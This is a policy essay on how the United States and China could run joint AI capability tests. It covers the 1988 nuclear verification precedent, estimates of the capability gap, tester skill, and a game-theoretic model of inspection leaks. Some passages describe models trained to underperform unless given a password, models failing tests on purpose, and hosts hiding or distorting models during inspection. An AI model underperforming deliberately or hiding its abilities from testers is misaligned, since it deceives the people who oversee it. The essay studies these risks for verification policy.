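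Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats settle the dispute. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to test their methods against each other. Each would set off one nuclear explosion at its own site, and both would measure both explosions. The first took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second on September 14 at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

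The Nevada results embarrassed Washington. Two CORRTEX cables reportedly gave yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the legal limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. TASS ran a headline about CORRTEX registering an American "violation". The State Department insisted that the test was legal, and it probably was. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the cable measurements were 11% to 16% too high, which is well within CORRTEX's expected error.

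Soviet scientists had now seen the American method up close and knew that it could make a legal test look illegal. The Americans had measured an explosion at the Soviet site, and Moscow also gave them the yields of five earlier tests, so they could correct their seismic formula with real Soviet data. The United States refused to release the Soviet figures, even though, by van der Vink and Paine's account, Moscow had given permission. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how the two methods compared in Kazakhstan.

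On the day of the second test, the White House said in a statement that CORRTEX had proved effective and that Moscow should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

In June 1990, the two governments signed a new verification protocol to the treaty that kept both methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side could use CORRTEX-style measurements at the other's site and seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment's success with leading to ratification on December 11, 1990.

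Van der Vink and Paine are less impressed by the experiment. They think seismology had been good enough for years and the real obstacle was American reluctance to limit testing further. If they are right, the experiment removed an excuse more than it solved a technical problem. Removing that excuse would still be useful in AI, where both governments can easily cite the difficulty of verification as a reason to do nothing.

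The experiment supports joint reference testing because two rivals with different methods measured the same thing, compared results and used what they learned to agree on rules. But the Alaskan test shows that a correction from one place may not work in another, and a margin from GLM-5.2 could fail on Mythos for much the same reason.

An explosion also has a single yield that doesn't depend on the skill of the people measuring it, so the host can often tell the visitors roughly what they should have found. The host can't do this for an AI model, because nobody knows its true maximum score. The Americans could show the Soviets how CORRTEX worked because the cable doesn't increase the yield it measures, whereas a good elicitation method improves the performance of the model being tested.

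### What rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent and ask which kinds of AI safety work are least risky to share. They consider whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

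Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on research into verification mechanisms and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. A verification mechanism can confirm a claim both sides already know about, such as how much computing power a developer used, without uncovering anything new about the model. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. Evaluations are harder to share because they can include elicitation techniques. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved models' scores on many tests and later became part of how some of them normally work.

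Joint reference testing avoids the most worrying part of evaluation because neither side reveals its techniques. Neither side gives its rival access to private models or testing systems, either. The tasks still carry some risk because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a good test of a dangerous ability also lets developers measure their progress toward it. That is a reason to start with abilities that neither government minds discussing, although results on harmless tasks would be a poor guide to the gap between the two sides' hacking abilities.

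Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, propose a different division between what to share and what to keep secret. They want the two governments to discuss how to organize red teams, automate some of the work, and test models that are part of other software. They also suggest comparing methods for laboratory studies that use harmless experiments as stand-ins to measure whether AI helps people make dangerous substances. Neither side would reveal its specific tactics for making models misbehave or the biological and chemical knowledge involved.

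Knight and Singer propose that governments exchange general methods, but they do not propose a shared reference model. In joint reference testing, governments would exchange results. The two approaches would work well together. General advice might have helped the institutes in the 2024 pilot agree in advance on how to read a model's answers, which would have prevented the false gap in the math scores. But Knight and Singer's distinction between method and tactic is hard to maintain. "Let the model use a code editor" sounds like general advice, but it could also raise a rival's scores. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable and wants to keep it small. He would share, even with an adversary, a technique that made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

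*America and China Can Make AI Safer* also argues that China needs to build up its testing capacity before cooperation can achieve much. China can build on the work of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which tested 18 models for seven kinds of serious risk in July 2025. CAISI already tests Chinese open-weight models. If both bodies ran the same tasks on the same DeepSeek model and exchanged total scores, the two governments would have a first estimate of the gap in testing skill without either opening a secret model to the other.

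There is also a case for running joint tests before either side needs the results. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines U.S. decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology. Earlier contacts helped with the Soviet Union, while a lack of them hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favor it. A joint test on a public model would give American and Chinese testers a reason to meet, and neither side would lose much if the results turned out to be useless. The main difficulty would be agreeing on the tasks, because the United States has classified the hacking tests it cares about most.

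## How large the gaps are and how long they last

Safety margins, payments and delays all depend on an estimate of the capability gap, and that estimate has to stay roughly right for as long as the agreement lasts. The United States gives away little by opening its models to testing if China is a few weeks behind, but almost any test would teach China something if it is years behind. Estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

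### Comparing public models

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. (CAISI (2025) had also found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking behind the previous November, though it was then the best Chinese model.)

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It gave them tasks from nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then fitted a formula from educational testing:

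probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

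The size of the gap depends heavily on the task:

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Fixing real software | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Contest mathematics | 99% | 96% |

(CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from part of the test.)

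DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included unpublished tasks. Developers can't train on tasks they haven't seen, so on this point CAISI's number deserves more trust. But CAISI is part of a government competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one.

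Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave Congress a looser estimate the same month. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), he said that the top Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" and that American models were clearly ahead in math, coding and long tasks.

Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only two very recent American models. It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that the American lead may have collapsed.

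A week after the release, American and British government testers published very different results for the same model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two hacking tests. In the first, testers asked the model to write working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

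These results were preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run. Still, Kimi K3 seems to have been close to the best American models in general use and well behind them in hacking. The hacking gap matters more here because a testing agreement would probably be about abilities like hacking.

By October the hacking gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from Z.ai and the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. The best models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

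Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 also hacked six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. That would have looked out of reach for a Chinese model in July. GLM-5.3 worked out the attacks from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The browsers and tasks differed, so this test isn't directly comparable to the Chrome one. Still, a limit on building working browser attacks that might have applied only to American models in July would have applied to a Chinese one by November.

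Gaps look much smaller when measured in percent. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Percentages like these tend to shrink as the best models approach perfect scores. In contest mathematics, V4 Pro scored only three points below GPT-5.5 but made about four times as many mistakes. SPAR (2026), a statistical comparison of 447 models, found that the measured gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

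Epoch AI finds that every model that has led its general index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In early 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, though this is not a direct measure of the gap between China and the United States.

The American lead has lasted, but individual American models have not stayed out of reach for much more than a year. This somewhat weakens the case against mutual access, because a secret that China would have discovered in seven months anyway is worth less than one it might never have found. It doesn't refute the case, because seven months with a model like Mythos could be long enough to do a lot of damage.

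### The models nobody outside can test

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. Companies finish models before they release them, and some they barely release at all. The gap between what the two countries actually have is roughly:

real gap = public gap + months the US holds its models back − months China holds its models back

*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a comment on an online forum, puts the real gap at about six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April and slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February, so the public gap looked like less than two months. But Anthropic was already running Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished its model only a couple of weeks before releasing it.

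A forum comment is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. It also implies that the public gap could soon overstate the real one, if DeepSeek's new release policy or the limits Beijing has discussed keep the best Chinese models private for longer. If the public gap is seven months, and American companies hold models privately for two months while Chinese companies hold them for half a month, the real gap is 8.5 months. If Chinese companies start holding theirs for four months, the public gap will grow to 10.5 months while the real one stays the same. American officials could then read the wider public gap as proof that their export controls were working, when it came from Chinese secrecy.

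### How much depends on the tester

The gap in testing skill is much harder to measure, because the United States and China haven't published scores for the same model under comparable conditions. But plenty of evidence shows that the tester affects the score.

The best-known example is the instruction to think step by step. When researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google added it to a set of school math problems in 2022, a model's score rose from about 10% to 41%. A published technique like this can stop giving its inventors an advantage when rivals adopt it or developers build it into the model. Both have happened here, so the instruction now adds little.

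The allied governments' 2024 pilot gives some idea of how testing skill compares with model progress. With the same model, the American institute got a score 9.4 points higher than the British one on the reading test, mostly through better prompts. A difference like that equals about 100 points on CAISI's scale, on which American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. By that rough conversion, better prompts were worth a little under two months of progress. That is less than the usual estimates of China's lag, but enough to hide a breach by a model near the limit.

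The effect could easily be larger in hacking tests, where the tester also decides how many tokens the model may use. Earlier in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% on the simulated company network it later used to test Kimi K3. This took no special skill. The number of attempts also matters. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, so a tester with time for only three would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

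Further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training them on a few good worked examples was often enough to bring out the hidden ability. This method requires access to the model's weights or help from its owner, so a skilled tester who can only send queries may do worse than a mediocre one with the weights.

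Even official American scores fall well short of the most a model can do. CAISI tested V4 Pro's agent skills with a simple ready-made agent from Inspect, a free testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute. It kept token budgets and agent software the same across models. This is right for comparing models, but a government checking compliance with a limit would want to push each model as hard as it could. CAISI says that its scores on one well-known software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and that differences in prompts, agent software and budgets are the likely reason.

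### What a trailing state could learn by itself

A trailing state could close part of the elicitation gap without help. Inspect is free, researchers publish most general prompting techniques, and Chinese testers can practice on Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop the American and British testers from using it for hacking. Practice on an open model should improve the Chinese testers' results on closed models, although those will be stronger.

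Computing power is probably not much of an obstacle either. At DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro, 100 million tokens cost at most $348, so ten full attempts on the simulated network, at 100 million tokens each, would cost at most about $3,500. Using a top American model would cost more, but a government could still easily afford it. Retraining a very large model takes more chips, though far fewer than building it did. China's shortage of chips limits the models it can build much more than the tests it can run.

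Secret knowledge about what to look for is harder to get. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon has to recognize a correct answer, and the people who can do that mostly work in classified laboratories. The same is true of the most advanced hacking. China has its own nuclear weapons designers and government hackers, but they would have to work with people who understand AI models, and they would need test tasks that don't reveal China's own secrets.

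Testers also gain skill by practicing on the strongest models after the owners have switched off the safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models this way in July. Chinese testers can't get that experience from an open model, and the United States isn't offering it. So the part of the elicitation gap most likely to last comes from access and secrecy, and time alone won't close it.

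### Who would do the testing

The American government has CAISI for general testing and its nuclear weapons agency for secret assessments of nuclear risk. Private groups also test models. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

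China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in early 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Its members have serious researchers, as the Shanghai laboratory showed by testing 18 models in 2025. But the network has mainly represented China abroad, and it has no power to demand an unreleased model from Alibaba for testing.

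American testing isn't clearly better organized than Chinese testing. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, while the American executive order rules out compulsory licensing. Beijing therefore already has the legal power to examine models before release, but it mostly uses that power to look for banned content, especially political content, rather than dangerous capabilities. In the United States, the NSA's director decides which models count as dangerous, while much of the practical testing experience is at CAISI and the companies.

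The most skilled testers in both countries probably work for the companies that build the models. The SPAR comparison found that developers report scores about five points higher than independent testers get, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Some of that gap is surely salesmanship, but some may be skill. There is no sign in these figures that Chinese developers are worse at getting results from their own models.

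China could narrow the elicitation gap quickly by sending engineers from DeepSeek or Moonshot to do its testing. The United States would object, because those engineers could also make the best use of what they saw. Testers from a government institute would worry the United States less, but they would probably miss more. An agreement could bar testers from working for a developer for a year or two afterwards, but good engineers might refuse the job on those terms, and those who accepted would still know what they had learned when the ban ended.

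### Faster progress at the front

Chinese developers have stayed an average of seven months behind the leaders despite having far fewer chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chan attributes China's progress to more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas data centers and distillation. He told Congress that distillation doesn't fully explain it because Chinese laboratories are also making real discoveries. He expects export controls to slow China in the near term but not to stop it.

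A lag of about seven months would be a reasonable guess for the next few years if the leaders kept to their past pace, but they may now be speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

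METR attributes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI helping with the research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. If that's right, the leading company could widen its lead, because the company with the best model has the best research assistant. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

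This speed-up may not carry over directly to the gap between the two countries. METR studied one company, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. That may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. AI also can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Chinese researchers use AI assistants too, including their own open models, so some of the speed-up should reach them.

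Outsiders can't fully check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Rival governments could also disagree over a threshold, since even a friendly evaluator and a cooperative company can.

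The most recent signs point slightly toward a wider gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November, five points above the best score in October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, and linked the possible lag to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would still be well within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

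### Writing terms for a moving gap

Over about seven months, published estimates of the AI capability gap went from eight months to a couple of weeks, then to six or seven months for hacking, and then to as many as nine months. The United States and the Soviet Union took 16 years to ratify the limit on nuclear tests they signed in 1974. If an AI agreement took anything like that long, its terms would be based on a gap that no longer existed.

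A gap measured in months is also hard to interpret when the rate of progress changes. CAISI and Epoch AI measure how long ago an American model was as good as China's best is now. Negotiators care more about how long China will need to match what the United States already has. The two figures are the same only while both countries improve at the same steady rate.

Suppose the United States is seven points ahead of China on some index when they sign a testing agreement, and both countries are gaining one point a month. The agreement lets Chinese testers examine American models once the models are six months old. American progress then doubles to two points a month, and Chinese progress either stays at one or also doubles.

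| | At signing | A year later, only the US has sped up | A year later, both have sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag, looking backward | 7 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Time China needs to match the best American model | 7 months | 19 months | 3.5 months |
| Six-month-old American model against China's best | 1 point ahead | 7 points ahead | 5 points behind |

At signing, the delay works as intended, because Chinese testers see something China would have built about a month later. If only the United States speeds up, the same clause soon exposes models that China would have needed seven more months to match. The backward-looking lag grows by only two and a half months in this case, so officials watching the usual estimates would badly underestimate how much more the clause was revealing. If both countries speed up, Chinese testers examine models weaker than their own and learn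 almost nothing about what the United States can do now.

Fast imitation is a problem for any clause that treats the two states differently. An agreement might test only American models because only they can cross its limit when it begins. If the pattern since 2023 holds, a Chinese model would reach the same level within four to 14 months, and one of the two possible violators would then go untested. Compensation has the same problem, because a payment set for secrets worth seven months of progress is far too high once the gap shrinks to two months.

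It would help to review the terms every three months and to base them on measured capability instead of the calendar. For example, the United States could agree to let Chinese testers examine its newest model that scores no more than one point above the best model China has opened to American testers. China would then have a reason to open its best model, since a stronger Chinese model would give its testers access to a stronger American one, though it would have to weigh that against the sanctions a strong model might attract. The rule would protect American secrets however fast either side advanced, but it could leave China without assurance about the strongest American models. In the case where only the United States speeds up, its best model after a year would score 18 points above any model the rule allowed Chinese testers to examine.

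## How much a test reveals beyond its verdict

A testing agreement can fail because the testers see too little to catch a cheat, or because they see so much that they would rather exploit what they learn than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They call it the transparency–security trade-off and use it to explain failures of arms control from Europe between the world wars to Iraq in the 1990s. They don't discuss AI, but their model helps show how much a test could reveal beyond its verdict before the agreement fails, and why that amount is smaller when one side tests better than the other.

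### Coe and Vaynman's model

One state could secretly arm while a second state monitors it. If the first state succeeds in arming, it can demand better terms in every later dispute. The monitor may respond with a war or its own arms buildup, which would be expensive for both states. They could avoid that expense with a deal in which the first state does not arm and the monitor gives it better terms now.

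The deal works only if the first state does at least as well by complying as by cheating. Coe and Vaynman write this as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ (delta) is how much a state values the next period compared with the present one. At 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90% of the same benefit today.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within one period.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.
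- S is the surplus, meaning everything the two states together save by having the deal.
- k is what the attempt costs the cheat.
- W is what the cheat's position is worth if the attempt succeeds.
- V is what the cheat's position is worth if the deal collapses and the monitor punishes it.

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain, after costs. S is the largest reward the monitor could offer for complying. The cheat loses S if the attempt fails and the monitor notices, or if the attempt succeeds, because in the model everybody can then see the new weapons.

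Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, k is 0.1 and W − V is 8 (all invented numbers). If an attempt to cheat has a 10% chance of success each period, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.62. The left side is 0.18 + 1.62τ, so τ must be at least 0.44/1.62, or about 27%, which means the monitor can miss almost three attempts in four and still deter cheating.

If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the right side rises to 1.34 and the left side becomes 0.36 + 1.44τ, so τ must be at least 0.98/1.44, or about 68%. Faster cheating steeply raises the detection required, because the cheat is more likely to finish before anyone notices. With these numbers, even perfect detection wouldn't be enough if λ were above about 26%. Coe and Vaynman rule out that case by assuming periods are short enough that the monitor can always look again before the cheat gets very far.

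If monitoring revealed only whether the other state was arming, the two states could inspect each other more until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman prove that an arms control deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why such deals are so rare. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the other things inspectors see, such as where a base is weak or how good its equipment is, because a state that learns enough from inspections may do better by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the deal.

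Leaks give the monitor a reason to break the deal, and they also shrink the surplus S, which is what remains after each state has received what it could get without the deal. With δ at 0.9, the total at stake over all periods is 10. Suppose that if the deal broke down, the monitor would get 7 and the other state 1, which leaves a surplus of 2. The table shows what happens as leaks raise what the monitor would get without the deal and nothing else changes.

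| What the monitor would get by breaking the deal | Surplus S | Detection needed if λ is 0.1 | Detection needed if λ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (no leaks) | 2 | 27% | 68% |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 99% |
| 8 | 1 | 65% | Impossible |

More detection usually requires more access, and more access causes more leaks, which raise the level of detection needed. With λ at 0.1, no division of the 10 would keep both states in the deal once the monitor could get more than about 8.3 by breaking it. So the monitor needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it would gain more by breaking the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

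How much an inspection reveals beyond whether a state is obeying a limit depends on what Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets, the ones an inspector can hardly avoid seeing while checking the limit. They think a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to verify than a ban on assembling it into bombs. Production takes a few large plants, but assembly could happen quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to search them all.

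### Unequal testers

The model's terms fit AI only loosely. Cheating becomes building or deploying an AI model over the agreed limit, τ becomes the chance that testers catch it, and the leaks are whatever else the testers learn. In an online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm and both can be monitored. A mutual agreement therefore needs room between the floor and the ceiling both when the leading state tests and when the trailing state does.

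A better tester needs less access to reach the same chance of detection. Suppose a model is over the limit, and each attempt by the leading state's testers has a 2% chance of revealing this, against 0.5% for the trailing state's testers. To have a 27% chance of detection, the leading state needs 16 attempts and the trailing state needs 64.

But the two states probably don't need the same chance of detection, since the leading state could break a demanding limit sooner. If λ is 0.2 for the leading state and 0.1 for the trailing state, the trailing state needs a 68% chance of detection, which takes 228 attempts, while the leading state still needs only 16 attempts. The trailing state is also testing the more valuable models. If one output from an American model is worth three times as much to a rival as one from a Chinese model, China's testing would leak about 43 times as much value as America's.

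The leading state's models require the most access to test, yet they are also the models to which it can safely give the least access. It might therefore be possible to give American testers more than enough access to Chinese models safely, but impossible to give Chinese testers enough access to American ones. A payment could compensate the United States for its losses, but it wouldn't make the Chinese testers' access any safer.

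Testers can't detect a model that the host never shows them, however many attempts they get. If the trailing state thinks there is a 40% chance that a cheating host would keep its illegal model out of the tests, its chance of detection can't exceed 60%, however skilled its testers are, which is below the 68% it needs.

AI also differs from weapons in ways that make the trade-off worse. Knowing the weak point of a missile base is useful mainly in a war, so an inspector's government has to break the deal to benefit from it. But a laboratory can immediately use a training trick it learned from a test, so the monitoring state might benefit from the leak while still keeping the agreement.

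A successful cheat might also stay hidden, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when a state has armed. A government could secretly run a hacking model for months. If it kept collecting the reward for compliance during that time, the λS part would drop out of the left side, and the required chances of detection would rise from 27% to about 38% and from 68% to about 93%.

The model assumes that a monitor can miss a violation but never detects one that isn't there. This fits AI rather well, because a test score can also miss a violation but won't falsely indicate one unless a weak tester adds too large a safety margin.

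Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder for an open society whose civilian companies own the sites than for a secretive one whose military owns them. By that reasoning, the United States should find inspection easier to accept than China does. I doubt that holds for AI, because the American companies that own the models also hold the country's most valuable AI secrets.

States can also do without inspection and rely on their own intelligence agencies. Coe and Vaynman think this works much better for warships than for cyber weapons, because warships are large and easy to identify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are a little more hopeful. They think a rival's intelligence agencies might notice a very powerful model from its effects on an economy or an army. But they think models used for hacking or AI research would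 be hard to spot, and those are two of the uses that governments would most want to limit.

### Outputs that train a rival's model

The best-documented kind of leakage is distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

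Anthropic says the three companies wanted Claude's strongest skills, including coding and using tools. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A model trained on such text can learn how to work a problem as well as the answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which provides the feedback needed to train a model by trial and error. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

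The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions to harvest outputs, according to the online law journal Just Security. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned, in a letter seen by Reuters, that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

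*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the agency responsible for defending civilian networks), sets out the US government's September accusation against six Chinese companies. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked fast, since Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and returned on July 1, and Kimi K3 came out that same month.

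Chinese officials reject all this. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in America, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distill Chinese models. Reporting the ministry's reply in Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) add that the American agencies provided no evidence.

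They have a point about the public evidence. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses and other request data, in some cases to particular researchers, but outsiders can't check this. The agencies were also careless with dates, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though neither had been released by then. Still, large campaigns seem likely to have taken place, because several American companies and the government describe the same pattern, and China's commerce ministry defends the practice as normal more than it denies it.

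How much they helped is much less certain. None of the accusers has published a comparison between a Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs and the same model trained without them. The volume of traffic is a poor guide, since DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted but has built stronger models than one would expect from that share. Anthropic could also count only the traffic it caught, and only to its own models. Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If they are right, copying can shorten a lead but not reverse it. Even a shorter lead could be a problem for a testing agreement, because a follower that matches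 the best model of a few months earlier may already be over the limit.

### How a test compares with a copying campaign

A test seems harmless if judged by its number of exchanges. A hundred tasks with ten attempts each produce a thousand conversations, while the campaigns that Anthropic described involved 16 million exchanges.

Measured in tokens, a test can come closer in size to the companies' campaigns. Britain's AI Security Institute has allowed 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated company network, so ten attempts could use a billion. The American agencies counted the output of all six companies' campaigns in billions. Much of a test's total is probably text that the model rereads at each step instead of writing, and a billion tokens about one network are less varied than a billion from a deliberate campaign. But the test's tokens would all concern the skill that the two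 states had agreed to limit.

A rival may need only a few complete records of successful attacks to improve its own model. In the 2024 experiment with password-locked models, a few good worked examples were often enough to bring out an ability that a model already had. A few attack records might do something similar for a Chinese model that is nearly able to carry out such attacks, but they would help much less if the model lacked the underlying skill.

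Defenses against distillation don't work well in a test. The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect that a customer is copying, so that the copies are less useful. A host that did this to visiting testers would corrupt the test, and the visitors couldn't tell whether it was protecting its model or cheating. Hiding the model's reasoning would also weaken the test, since the reasoning can help a tester notice that a model is failing on purpose. Even outside a testing agreement, Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that Washington's countermeasures will worry Chinese laboratories much.

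The host can safely limit what visitors take home. It could let them watch an attack on a screen and leave with notes and a score, but no files. They would remember the general approach, which is somewhat useful, but a developer can't train a model on a tester's memories. Withholding files wouldn't do much to contain a single dangerous idea that fits in a sentence.

### Design, weights and the visitor's own secrets

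A tester can also use queries to learn something about how a developer built a model. The speed and price of the answers are clues to the model's size, and its mistakes are clues to its training. Scher and Thiergart point to work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on inferring the hidden properties of commercial models. In 2024 Carlini's team used the ordinary paid service to recover one layer of some OpenAI models, a very small part of each, for less than $20 in the cheapest cases. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder, and a host could do the same by returning only plain text. On present evidence, queries reveal a model's abilities faster than its design.

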